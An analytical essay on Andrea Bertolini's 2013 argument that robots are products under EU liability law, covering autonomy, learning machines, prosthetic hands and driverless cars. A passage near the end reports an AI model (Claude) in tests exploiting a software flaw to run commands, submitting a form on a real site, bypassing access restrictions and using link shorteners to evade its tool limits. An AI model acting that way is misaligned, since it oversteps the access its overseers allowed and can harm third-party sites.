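# Andrea Bertolini's "Robots as Products": who should pay when a robot causes harm

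## The 2013 article and why it rejects a single law for robots

Product liability rules make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, such as a car, medicine or household appliance. Whether these rules also suit robots became a practical question in the early 2010s, as machines that work without a human at the controls began to move from factories into streets, hospitals and homes. In *Robots as Products* (2013), Andrea Bertolini argued that robots are legally products, and that neither their autonomy nor their ability to learn is in itself a reason to change who pays. He disagreed with some scholars, who thought that such machines break the link between the maker and the accident. In his view, anyone who wants a special rule has to justify it for one kind of robot at a time.

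Bertolini was then a post-doctoral fellow in private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa. The article appeared in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*, volume 5, issue 2, pages 214–247. It came out of RoboLaw, an EU-funded project to find out whether existing law could deal with new kinds of robot and to draft guidelines for European policymakers. Some of the demand came from industry. Researchers and manufacturers complained that they could not judge their own risks and duties until somebody had worked out how the law applied to them, according to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. The project also found that none of the legal systems it studied gave robots legal personality, the status of being able to hold rights, duties and property. If a robot injures someone, then, a human or a company pays, or the victim bears the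 loss.

### Fault, strict liability and defect

Fault-based liability makes a person pay for harm only if they were careless or intended it, while strict liability applies whether or not they were careless. If the battery of a robot vacuum cleaner catches fire and burns down a flat, a fault-based rule requires the tenant to show that the manufacturer did something wrong, perhaps that it skipped a test other firms run. Under a strict rule, it does not matter how careful the manufacturer was.

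European makers have been strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985, "the 1985 Directive"), which was in force when Bertolini wrote. The rule is strict only in that the victim need not prove negligence, as EUR-Lex's *Defective products*, the EU's official summary, explains. A victim can still lose, because Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two.

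Article 6 defines a defect as a lack of the safety "which a person is entitled to expect", given how the maker presented the product, how one could reasonably expect it to be used, and when it went on the market. Because the test concerns safety rather than quality, a robot mower is defective if it fails to stop at a child's foot, but not if it merely leaves tufts of grass.

Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a maker escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time the product went on the market, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Article 15 lets each member state drop this defence, so a maker can be liable for an accident in one country but not for the same accident in another. Bertolini thinks the defence makes the rule less strict, and he welcomes that. His claim that existing rules can cover new machines depends on open-ended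 standards like this one, above all on foreseeability. That standard asks whether the knowledge available when the maker produced the thing would have allowed someone to anticipate the risk.

### A word from fiction

Before asking what the law of robots should be, Bertolini argues that the word "robot" doesn't identify anything that a law could be about. The word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where it means enslaved labour, and neither engineers nor lawyers ever gave it a technical meaning. Most people still picture something like the metal woman in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, while specialists count the steering aid on a tractor as a robot. Bertolini expects the fictional picture to stir up fears that hold back useful machines and to lead lawmakers to write rules that fit no actual device.

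Bertolini finds no usable definition of a robot in the dictionaries. Merriam-Webster starts from a machine that looks like a human being and walks or talks, which leaves out vacuum cleaners and surgical robots. Designers often avoid a human look on purpose, because people find near-human machines unsettling. The Oxford dictionary's entry covers programmable machines, the software that search engines use to scan the web and, in South African usage, traffic lights. Researchers' definitions are more exact, but each is written for a particular field, and they contradict one another. A group of Italian lawyers had proposed a minimal definition, a machine that autonomously performs a task. Bertolini objects that autonomy is only one of several ways to control a robot, and that plenty of other devices run unattended. He and Erica Palmerini, RoboLaw's coordinator, give the example of a cash dispenser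 in a later chapter in Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues' *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), a collection for the European Parliament.

He then offers a definition of his own, for description only. A robot is a machine that

- may have a physical body or may consist of software alone;
- works under a human's direct control, under supervision or by itself;
- performs simple or complex tasks, which can involve choices that nobody fixed in advance but which serve a result that its user, creator or programmer has set;
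- may, among other things, alter its surroundings;
- may interact and cooperate with humans in various ways.

Almost anything with a processor fits this definition, which shows that a definition broad enough to cover every robot is too broad to base a rule on. Bertolini headed the part of the article that defines robots "a pointless exercise", but the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna presents the article on its website as a great contribution because it defines them.

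Bertolini wants to classify robots instead of defining them. He would sort them by embodiment, level of autonomy, function, environment and interaction with humans, five criteria from a taxonomy that Pericle Salvini prepared for RoboLaw. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car have similar levels of autonomy because both operate unattended. But their functions and environments are very different, which is why the car can kill a pedestrian while the vacuum cleaner is more likely to scuff a skirting board.

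Other European researchers had already taken the opposite approach. In 2012 Christophe Leroux and eighteen co-authors, including Salvini, wrote a proposed green paper (a discussion document that precedes legislation) on legal issues in robotics for euRobotics, an EU-backed effort to coordinate the field. Bertolini describes their method as a top-down search for sets of rules that most, if not all, robots could share. He answers that the technical differences between robots matter too much for this, and that a lawyer who ignores them misunderstands the problem. In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, a position paper he wrote after the European Parliament passed a resolution on robots, he still calls a single body of rules for every kind of robot impossible.

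The origin of the word "robot" is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. Legislatures often give ordinary words legal meanings, and South Korea did so with this one in a 2008 act, which Bertolini cites, to promote the development and distribution of "intelligent robots". But that act is meant to build up an industry, and a ministry can subsidise a loosely defined group of machines without harm. A law that decides who compensates whom needs a more precise definition.

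The diversity of robots is not enough to rule out a single law for them. Product liability is one body of rules for toys, drugs and aircraft parts, which differ from one another at least as much as robots do, and Bertolini is content to apply it to all of them. His argument needs a narrower claim, which I think is easier to defend: a *special* rule for robots makes sense only if robots share some trait that other products lack and that bears on who should pay. Nobody had found such a trait in robots' shape, task or setting, so the remaining candidate was autonomy.

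### Three meanings of autonomy

Bertolini identifies three meanings of "autonomous" among writers who said that autonomous robots had outgrown the law. Some meant self-awareness that leads to free will, some meant the ability to operate intelligently in an environment without supervision, and others meant the ability to learn. He treats learning separately because it is the basis of Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", the claim that nobody can justly bear responsibility for what a learning machine does. For the other two meanings he uses terms that he credits to Mathias Gutman, Benjamin Rathgeber and Tareq Syed. Strong autonomy is self-awareness and free will, the capacity to set one's own goals, while weak autonomy is working without human supervision towards goals that a human has set.

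Bertolini thinks much of the alarm came from treating autonomy and unpredictability as the same thing. A machine that runs by itself may follow its program exactly every time, while one operated by a person may still do something nobody expected.

Driverless cars, drones and robot vacuum cleaners are weakly autonomous. They may have great latitude in how they reach a goal, but someone else sets it. Bertolini compares this to the law of agency, under which one person acts on another's behalf. An agent sent to buy a house may choose the house and negotiate the terms, and the contract still binds the client. A robot is not a person, so it is not an agent in this legal sense. But the comparison shows that the law already assigns consequences to whoever set the aim, even when another person independently chose the means.

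### Strong autonomy

Bertolini treats strongly autonomous machines separately. He starts from the philosophical idea of a moral agent, a being that acts freely and pursues its own ends. Anything else merely behaves, in that certain conditions produce a certain result. A machine that became a moral agent would stop being a thing that people own and become a legal subject, which would change who pays for harm. It could own property and compensate its victims from it, and it would fear punishment because it would value its existence and freedom. He says existing liability rules would be enough. Whether such machines should have equal rights would be a political choice. He remarks that Roman slave law and racial laws offer models for granting them fewer rights, and that anyone who denied them equality could rightly be accused of discrimination.

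No robot of 2013 came near strong autonomy. Programmers gave each machine its task, and it handled symbols well without understanding what they meant. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems still lack genuine autonomy because they operate within objectives that their makers programmed. Bertolini's test for strong autonomy, adapted from Alan Turing's, is less convincing now. Under it, a robot is strongly autonomous if and only if it can develop rational explanations for its actions and so show intention. Language models now give reasons for what they do when asked, and few people infer free will from this. The other condition for strong autonomy, that the machine set its own goals, is still of some use.

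Bertolini reports an argument from Gutman and his co-authors that "artificial moral agent" is a contradiction in terms. It begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means. People make an artificial agent for some purpose, so it is a means, and no later decision of the machine can change that. If the maker instead creates the machine as an end in itself, that is still the maker's decision, and the maker is responsible for it. In both cases someone else decided what the machine would be, so it was never free, as a moral agent must be.

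By the same reasoning, people could not be free, since no child decides to be born. Parents choose to have children, sometimes for a purpose such as an heir or help on the farm, and the children still grow up into free adults. A creator's responsibility doesn't cancel the freedom of what it created either. As Bertolini points out later in the same article, some legal systems make parents pay for harm that their children do, and nobody concludes that the children are things. The appeal to Kant also works against the argument, because his principle governs how one treats rational beings. A maker who used a rational being as a mere tool would wrong it, which is possible only if it was more than a tool to begin with.

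A defender could answer that engineers fix a machine's goals far more tightly than parents fix a child's. That is a better argument, but how much a design determines is a matter of degree and of engineering, so the argument cannot rule out a free machine in principle. Bertolini does not press the point. He grants that some readers will think such a machine deserves rights whatever the philosophers say, and then asks whether anyone should make one.

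Bertolini argues that a robot cannot be both strongly autonomous and safe. People build robots to outdo humans in strength or analysis. If such a robot is free, it can choose badly, or choose well by a standard that is bad for people, as choices that are good for people are often bad for animals. Humans would risk domination by a superior being and could do nothing to prevent it. If its makers program it so that it cannot do harm, its behaviour is determined, so it is a tool again and the law has no reason to treat it as anything else.

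The dilemma does not account for ordinary people. Most adults could commit murder but do not, because upbringing and character have made it unthinkable to them, and nobody calls them tools for that reason. A maker might likewise shape a machine's character without dictating each choice. There is serious doubt about whether anyone knows how to do this reliably, but that is not the objection Bertolini raises. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim two pages earlier that these beings would fear punishment and that existing law would cope with them. If that is so, it is unclear why they should be beyond control.

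He can escape the inconsistency only by assuming that robots would be *superior*, since the threat of prison would hardly deter something stronger than the police. But then the danger comes from the machine's power, not its freedom. A free robot with an ordinary person's abilities would be about as dangerous as one more person, while a very capable machine with no will of its own could do enormous damage pursuing a goal that a human had set carelessly. Wheeler makes a related argument in *Autonomy*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. After describing the fear of a superintelligence with its own goals, he suggests that a different class of autonomous systems is arguably the more pressing concern.

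Bertolini gave a simpler reason a year later in *RoboLaw* (2014), a piece for the robotics website Robohub. People want robots to make their lives easier, and a robot that could decide whether to do its job would defeat that purpose. This explains why a sensible manufacturer would not set out to build such a robot, but it does not rule out someone building one out of curiosity or by accident.

### Everything else is a product

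The liability argument depends little on these two steps. Bertolini uses strong autonomy only to mark the point at which a thing would become a subject, and he needs to show only that no existing robot has reached it. He concludes that things short of that point are objects, artefacts that people design and make to serve human needs, "otherwise known as products". A legislature might still give some robots legal personality for convenience, as it does with companies, but nothing in the nature of the machines would require it.

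Some writers reject the choice between person and product. The French technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan, in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015), agrees that robots cannot have the legal status of humans, but he denies that they are things and wants a separate category for them. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose three tiers. Industrial arms and diagnostic software would stay under a tougher form of product liability. Companion robots and AI tutors would bring duties of care, because people grow attached to them and suffer when someone takes them away. Limited legal personality would be reserved for deeply integrated agents, and all the examples they give of these are in the future.

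Their middle tier covers a harm that the 1985 Directive was not designed for. That is no reason to take injuries such as burns or broken arms, which Bertolini had in mind, out of product liability. Their view on his main question is closer to his than their title suggests.

Bertolini's conclusion that robots are products has a gap, because his definition allows a robot to be only software. Article 2 of the 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable, and added electricity, but did not mention software. The label "product" therefore described the law in 2013 for robots with a body, but was an assumption for those that were only software. European legislation did not explicitly define software as a product until the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024).

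## Machines that learn: the lift and the Mars rover

Classing robots as products settles which rules apply to them, but leaves open whether those rules are fair to the maker of a machine that learns. Such a machine may behave differently a year after the sale than it did in testing. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such machines create a responsibility gap, and much of Bertolini's article replies to him.

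### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the device will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, since everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody is responsible for some accidents. If a NASA technician is steering a Mars vehicle by radio through a sandstorm, with a twenty-minute delay, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society bears the loss.

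Bertolini then supposes that the rover steers itself and learns. It stores a video image and an estimate of how hard the crossing was each time it crosses a stretch of ground. When it meets similar-looking ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience gathered on Mars, which was never part of the program.

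The lift in Matthias's other main example learns the traffic patterns of an office tower to keep waiting times short. One day it leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting time. But the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait, so Matthias thinks it unjust to hold it responsible.

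His technical reason is that a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between artificial neurons. Engineers can feed in test patterns and check the outputs, but they cannot tell from the weights what the network has or hasn't learned. Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error, makes this harder because the weights keep changing while the machine is in use. Matthias imagines a tower with ninety floors, sixteen lifts and a week-long conference on floor 34. A good system will learn to leave idle lifts on that floor, then unlearn this when the conference ends. It can do so only by trying things that sometimes turn out wrong, so it cannot work without making errors.

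He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which explains much of his disagreement with Bertolini.

### Training before the sale, learning after it

Bertolini first sets aside machines that only appear to learn. A robot cook that downloads a recipe is running new software, as any computer does, and whoever wrote the software or built the hardware is responsible for its faults.

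When a machine does learn, Bertolini argues that its training belongs to the design phase. Some engineers "evolve" a control program by letting many random versions compete at a task, copying the best with small changes, and repeating this until one performs well enough. The maker then sells that version, which no longer evolves. Makers can also finish training a neural network before they sell it. A guide dog is fully trained before it goes to a blind person, and Bertolini would apply the same standard to a robot, which should be at least as safe as whatever already does the job. The maker chose the training method and decided when the result was good enough to sell, even though it did not write the behaviour line by line.

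This answers Matthias for any machine that stops learning when it leaves the factory, but not for the lift, which has to learn in its own building to be useful. Bertolini replies that the maker of such a machine chose to let it learn after the sale, and should do so only if existing knowledge allows safeguards that keep it safe. The 2024 Directive also addresses this concern. He doubts that the rover learns at all, since it was built to identify ground, assess it and store the result. In any case, he expects its makers to load it with all available data on terrain, test it on samples or imitations in a laboratory, and then road-test it extensively, which would make its behaviour much less unpredictable than Matthias supposes.

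The Mars rover is a poor example for that last point, because a rover needs to learn there when engineers lack data about the ground. The argument from choice is stronger, and it does not depend on exhaustive testing. A maker who releases a machine knowing that it will make mistakes has accepted those mistakes for the sake of what the machine can do. Matthias comes close to conceding this when he writes that the creator of a learning system "must explicitly permit" errors. He takes the permission as evidence of lost control, but it is also a decision that someone makes knowingly.

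Bertolini thinks the lift's maker should pay, for two reasons. First, traffic in a large building obviously varies, so the software should recognise exceptional days and not base its decisions entirely on them. Otherwise the lift is like the bird in Bertrand Russell's example, which expects to be fed every day because it always has been, and is then slaughtered. Second, the maker should have foreseen that someone would need a lift urgently, and included a way to override the program.

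Matthias and Bertolini both use a conference as their example, but Matthias wants the lift to adapt to the crowd, while Bertolini wants it to treat the crowd as an outlier. On the first morning, nobody may be able to tell the lift which response is right, so some errors will remain however good the software is. The override is the stronger half of Bertolini's reply, because it works whatever the lift has learned and whether or not anyone can interpret its network. There would need to be some limit on who may use it, though, because if every executive running late could use it, it would work no better than the ordinary call button.

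### Paying without control

A more general reply is that the law has never required direct control for liability. Employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully, because they profit from the work and so bear its costs. Bertolini points out that an adult employee acts with far more autonomy than any existing robot. Where the law makes parents liable, they pay for harm done by children, whose actions are harder to anticipate than a machine's. Bertolini cites a 1976 decision of Italy's Court of Cassation under which a parent remains liable even if the parent was away on holiday when the child did the damage. For Bertolini, liability in private law merely shifts a cost from one party to another. When lawmakers decide who should pay, they also consider who can insure against the harm and who can keep down the cost of handling claims.

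This shows that a victim can be owed compensation even when no one is to blame, since people often owe money without deserving reproach. It leaves open whether anyone is morally to blame for what the lift did, which Matthias also asked.

However, the comparisons do not show that the *maker* should pay. An employer resembles the firm that runs the lift at least as much as the factory that built it. To show that the maker should pay, Bertolini also needs his point that producers can insure themselves and spread the cost of accidents over everything they sell. That point depends on who can insure most cheaply, which may differ from one machine to the next.

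### Guide dogs

People who keep animals also pay for harm they did not directly control. In *Robots as Animals* (2009), Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed treating robots the same way, as a realistic arrangement until truly autonomous ones exist. The owner would then pay, rather than the maker as under product liability.

Bertolini rejects the comparison between robots and animals. The law makes keepers liable because even a trained animal is dangerous and unpredictable, cannot own property to pay with, and is kept for the keeper's benefit. A guide dog that chases a cat and trips its owner is following instinct rather than its training. A robot doing the same job may misjudge a kerb, or make a choice that its program allows but that turns out badly, but it has no instincts. He writes that the actions of such a machine "can be enumerated", however many there are.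 He does not rule out making owners liable, since they may be best placed to prevent an accident or to compensate for it, but that is a policy reason and does not depend on any likeness between robots and dogs.

Bertolini limits the contrast to robots that cannot modify themselves, so it does not cover the machines that worried Matthias. The cause of the fall also matters little to the blind person who falls. A simpler reason to treat a robot guide differently from a guide dog is that the robot's maker chooses its sensors, its software and the limits on what it may learn, whereas a dog trainer works with the instincts the animal already has. A rule that held only the owner liable would leave out the maker, who chose these features.

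### Unpredictable behaviour and unforeseeable risk

Bertolini argues that harm from a learning machine can be foreseeable even when the machine's behaviour is unpredictable. Critics of existing law tend to argue that because learning makes a machine unpredictable, its maker could not have foreseen the harm. Behaviour is unpredictable if nobody can say what the machine will do next. In product liability, a risk is unforeseeable only if existing knowledge did not allow anyone to recognise it, or if it came from a use too remote to anticipate. The lift's maker cannot say which floor the lift will neglect on a given day, but it can easily foresee that a few unusual days may skew what the software learns.

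Rachum Twaig (2020, *University of Illinois Law Review*) takes the opposite view. He treats the outcomes of AI as unforeseeable by definition and finds shortcomings in both product liability and negligence. Much of this dispute is about how precisely to describe the harm. It is foreseeable that the software will misjudge demand, but not that it will ignore the 34th floor at ten past nine because of last week's conference. In tort law, usually only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, which favours Bertolini. But if the type is as broad as "the machine makes a mistake", every error is foreseeable and the test no longer protects anyone.

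The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone treats foreseeability as a matter of degree, according to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019). His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was soon posting abuse. He thinks Microsoft's liability should depend on how far it could have foreseen this. He prefers this approach to strict liability because "one is rarely responsible for what one cannot foresee". A sliding scale suits Tay because Microsoft could expect users to teach the bot insults but could not know which ones. Bertolini can use a cruder test of foreseeability because he also requires the victim to prove that a safer design was possible.

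### What the lift's maker would owe

Bertolini calls the maker's liability for the missed meeting "a satisfactory and straightforward solution", but under the 1985 Directive the executive would get nothing. Article 9 covers only death, personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product. The property must also be of a kind ordinarily meant for private use, and the victim must have mainly used it that way. A lost business deal is none of these. The lift would probably not count as defective either, because it was slow rather than unsafe, like the mower that leaves tufts of grass. The executive might have a claim under a contract or some other national rule, but that would be a different argument.

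The rover is also a poor example for questions of liability, because it damages only itself. Matthias acknowledged the problem with the lift in a footnote, saying that there may be no legal liability for it, for example in German law, though one can still ask who is morally responsible. Another of his examples suits a lawyer better. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Bertolini's replies apply easily to this personal injury, because the maker could foresee that a toy able to change its own gait might hit a child, and could have capped its speed.

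To see how the law would handle a learning lift, then, the lift has to hurt someone. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by a cost-benefit test named after the judge Learned Hand. The maker is liable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose a lift learns to close its doors sooner because this shortens the average wait. The doors knock over a man with a walking frame, who breaks his hip. The maker could have set a minimum opening time that the learning software cannot change. In this example, with invented figures, the minimum time would have cost €4,000 in engineering and slower service over the life of the lift. It would have removed a 2% chance of a €300,000 injury, so P × L is €6,000. Because this is more than the precaution would have cost, the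 design is defective and the maker owes the man the full €300,000. If the minimum time would only have halved the risk, to 1%, it would have saved €3,000 in expected losses, which is less than its cost. The maker would then owe nothing, and the man would bear the loss himself.

This is close to asking whether the maker was careless, and Bertolini accepts that "strict" liability for design often works that way in practice. He thinks some European courts weigh risks and costs in nearly the same way.

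### Proving a safer design for an opaque network

The result in the example depends on how much the precaution would have reduced the risk, which the victim has to prove. An expert can simply read the setting on an ordinary door timer, but with a learning lift, the expert has to work out how the software would have behaved in that building under a different limit. The software's weights may also have changed since the accident.

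A safeguard outside the network makes this easier, because a person can see that lift doors should stay open long enough for a man with a walking frame without understanding the network's weights. The override on the 34th floor and a speed cap on a toy dog work the same way. Bertolini's confidence in existing law is most convincing for machines like these, whose safe limits a person can state in advance.

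Other errors have no such fix. Matthias describes a neural network that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it report cancer whenever it was in doubt, because missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm. Suppose a healthy woman undergoes needless surgery as a result. To prove that a safer design was possible, she would need a network that reads her sample correctly without missing more real tumours. Although the designers foresaw this kind of error, she loses under the cost-benefit test because they were probably right to accept it.

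Here something like the responsibility gap returns in a form that Bertolini's distinction does not address. The maker escapes liability because nobody can show that it should have done better, even though it knew of the risk. A European victim has a somewhat better chance, since the 1985 Directive requires proof of a defect but not of an alternative design. She could argue that patients are entitled to expect fewer false alarms, but she would need to persuade a court to set an acceptable number.

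### When nobody can list what the machine will do

Bertolini's claim that a robot's actions can be enumerated was reasonable in 2013. A lift, for example, goes to a floor and opens its doors, so its maker can list the possible errors and test for each one. General-purpose models are a harder case because the user picks the task.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, with a perfect score on the piano task, but no model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected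 an earlier Astra model to a cheap physical robot arm, which painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, although their slow responses and lower reliability are still drawbacks in safety-critical work. When such an agent operates a robot arm, neither the company that sells the arm nor the company that trained the model can list what the arm will do.

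The way these models learned fits Bertolini's argument better. Artificial Analysis let each model practise a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tested it in ten new scenes. What the model learned during practice was therefore stored in files that a person can open. Matthias did not object to systems that store their knowledge in explicit symbols, because people can inspect and correct them. He worried about networks that keep changing in ways people cannot see. In this test the opaque network was already trained, so its training belongs to the design phase, and people could read what the model learned afterwards.

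Readable notes do not make a machine's actions predictable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did during tests and everyday work at the company. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the cases involved US government sites. The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and a wrongly submitted form would rarely cause the kind of damage Article 9 covers. Still, they fit badly into Bertolini's account of how a robot goes wrong. A machine that works around a restriction has not simply misread its surroundings, and the workaround is hard to describe as a choice its makers had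 planned for. Such behaviour looks more like the example of the guide dog and the cat, although Claude was often pursuing its task when it did these things, while the dog abandons its own.

The premise about enumeration is therefore false for these models, but the conclusion that makers can be liable still largely holds. Although few people would have predicted the link-shortening trick, it is a known type of risk that a model might get round its limits, especially now that a developer has published examples. That makes it foreseeable under Bertolini's definition.

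The difficulty is again the safer design. A maker can fit a lift with a minimum door time because it knows what doors do. When it cannot list everything a machine might do, it cannot fit a safeguard for each action, so it has to restrict the machine as a whole. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this when it cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. Bertolini likewise recommends withholding the capacity from machines that nobody can make safe enough. A laboratory can do without live web access for a while, but a household robot that may do only what its maker has listed is no longer the general-purpose machine its buyer paid for. The cost of the precaution, B, is therefore very high, and the cost-benefit test will often favour the maker, even when the harm was foreseeable.

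## Driverless cars, prosthetic hands and vacuum cleaners

A rule that settles who pays for an accident can also discourage companies from building a useful machine. In the last part of the 2013 article, Bertolini therefore considers when a legislature should replace ordinary product liability for a particular kind of machine. He looks at how many people might use it, whether the market would fail to supply it, how much good it would do, and whether constitutional rights call for the state to support it, and he gives little weight to its technical sophistication.

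Using this method, Bertolini would leave robot vacuum cleaners under the same law as other household appliances, even though they work unattended. The case for a special rule is strongest for prosthetic hands, which he describes as neither autonomous nor able to learn.

### The prosthetic hand

A robotic hand detects electrical signals from the wearer's muscles or nerves, and software translates them into movements. Bertolini's *Robotic prostheses as products enhancing the rights of people with disabilities* (2015) cites experiments on monkeys in which the software reached an average accuracy of about 85%. The software is much more accurate with 900 milliseconds of signal than with 300, but a hand that takes nearly a second to start moving is impractical in daily life. A maker therefore has to accept some errors to sell a usable hand.

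The same error in a prosthetic hand can have very different consequences, because the hand goes everywhere with its wearer. If it fails while the wearer is carrying shopping, the eggs break. If it fails in a gym, a dropped weight may injure the wearer, and if it fails while the wearer is driving, other people may be killed. Wearers also find uses that the maker never thought of.

Bertolini drew on his RoboLaw research for a 2014 chapter in the collection by Heusel and colleagues. He mentions Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian with two prosthetic arms, one of which responded to nerve signals. Kandlbauer had permission to drive a specially adapted car, and died in a crash. Bertolini uses the case to show what a court would have to find out if someone claimed that the arm had failed, though he does not suggest that it did.

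A maker of prosthetic hands facing strict liability cannot easily estimate its liability costs, and it has few customers to spread them over. The United States has fewer than two million amputees, by Bertolini's figures, and not all of them could use a robotic limb. In an invented example, a €2 million judgment adds €4 to the cost of each car for a company that sells 500,000 a year, but €4,000 to the cost of each hand for a company that sells 500. Bertolini fears that companies would decide not to develop the hand. He expects victims to fare badly too, because proving a defect in such a device takes complex evidence.

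Bertolini proposes dealing with safety and compensation separately. Independent technical bodies would write detailed safety standards for each type of prosthesis, and users could no longer sue a maker whose device met them. A no-fault scheme would pay for accidents instead. Makers would contribute through a tax or a share of the sale price, and the state could add money. He prefers a public fund to private insurance because insurers may not want to serve such a small market.

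The 2015 article sets limits on the scheme. The scheme would generally not cover harm the wearer caused on purpose, or accidents unrelated to the limb, such as hitting someone with the natural arm. It might pay for serious bodily harm but not for other pain and suffering. A grossly negligent maker would lose its protection.

Bertolini also thinks the EU may have a legal duty to act. Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has ratified, commits states to "undertake or promote research and development" of assistive technology. This commitment supports subsidies more clearly than it supports a shield against lawsuits. The 2015 article acknowledges that one can read the clause as only a duty to make an effort, and that the European Commission pointed to research funding as a way of fulfilling it.

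The scheme also has a drawback for the people whose rights justify it. No-fault awards are usually lower than court damages, so a wearer injured by a defective hand might receive less than someone injured by a defective toaster. Lower awards may be a fair exchange for quick and certain payment, especially if the alternative is no hand. But that depends on whether strict liability really keeps prostheses off the market, which Bertolini predicts but does not measure. According to his Robohub author page, *Andrea Bertolini*, he has coordinated a project on liability for bionic limbs and exoskeletons since 2015, funded by the Italian Ministry of Research.

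Much of this reasoning would also apply to an old-fashioned cable-operated hook, which its wearer takes everywhere and which sells in small numbers. The reasons for a special rule therefore have little to do with the prosthetic hand being a robot, which supports Bertolini's general view.

### The driverless car

A driverless car is much more autonomous than a prosthetic hand, but Bertolini sees no great legal difference between it and an ordinary car. He considers special treatment for driverless cars because they could give mobility to children, the elderly and disabled people. Their potentially huge market also makes insurance practical. In 2013 he suggested that the law could require owners to insure their cars and to pay for accidents whether or not they were using the car. Lawmakers could then decide whether an owner may recover the money from the maker when the car malfunctioned.

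A compliance defence could protect the maker from this second claim. Under the 1985 Directive, obeying a regulation normally excuses a maker only if the regulation required the feature that caused the harm. For cars, Bertolini would consider excusing any maker that met the safety standard, but only under strict conditions. An independent, technically competent authority would have to set a narrow, demanding standard and update it regularly, and every car would need periodic inspections.

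Suppose a driverless car breaks a cyclist's leg and the owner's insurer pays her €40,000. If the car was defective, the insurer can recover the money from the maker. If the maker has a compliance defence, the insurer recovers nothing when the car met the standard, and owners bear the cost through their premiums. In the 2014 chapter, Bertolini doubts that makers would feel much safer if insurers could sue them in place of owners. He therefore suggests exempting the makers of certified cars from liability altogether.

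Much then depends on the standards. In his 2017 position paper on Robohub, Bertolini writes that adopting a standard takes too long for the current pace of innovation. A maker could therefore escape liability because its car met a standard that did not cover a danger everyone in the industry already knew about. He hoped that a European robotics agency would help, but it would need to work much faster than existing bodies to solve this problem.

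### How liability rules influence what companies build

In *Grounding the case for a European approach to the regulation of automated driving*, Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) argue that who pays for accidents also affects which cars reach the market. If owners pay for every accident, they will want to decide how much risk to take, so makers have reason to sell cars with a self-driving mode that the owner can switch off. If makers pay, even for the user's mistakes, they have reason to remove the steering wheel.

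The same article models why existing law slows the adoption of automated cars. In slightly simplified notation, the owner's expected liability is

R(owner) + E × [R(maker) + R(infrastructure)]

Each R is the share of the accident costs that party is responsible for. E measures how badly the legal system works. When E = 0, the owner can pass on everyone else's share, and when E = 1, the owner can pass on nothing.

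Suppose a car's accidents cost €1,000 a year on average, of which €200 is the owner's responsibility, €700 the maker's and €100 that of whoever runs the road infrastructure. If E is the share of the other parties' €800 that the owner ends up bearing, the owner bears €200 in total when E is 0, €600 when it is 0.5 and €1,000 when it is 1. For minor accidents E is probably close to 1, since owners won't hire a software expert over a dented door. The model also assumes that automated cars perform less well among human drivers, whose mistakes are hard for them to interpret, so early buyers are even worse off and slow adoption discourages further adoption.

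The model explains the owner's position better than it predicts designs. Makers that pay for accidents will raise their prices, as Bertolini and Riccaboni acknowledge, so buyers bear part of the cost under either rule. A company that builds, owns and operates a fleet of driverless taxis pays for accidents under either rule, so it has the same reasons to leave out the steering wheel.

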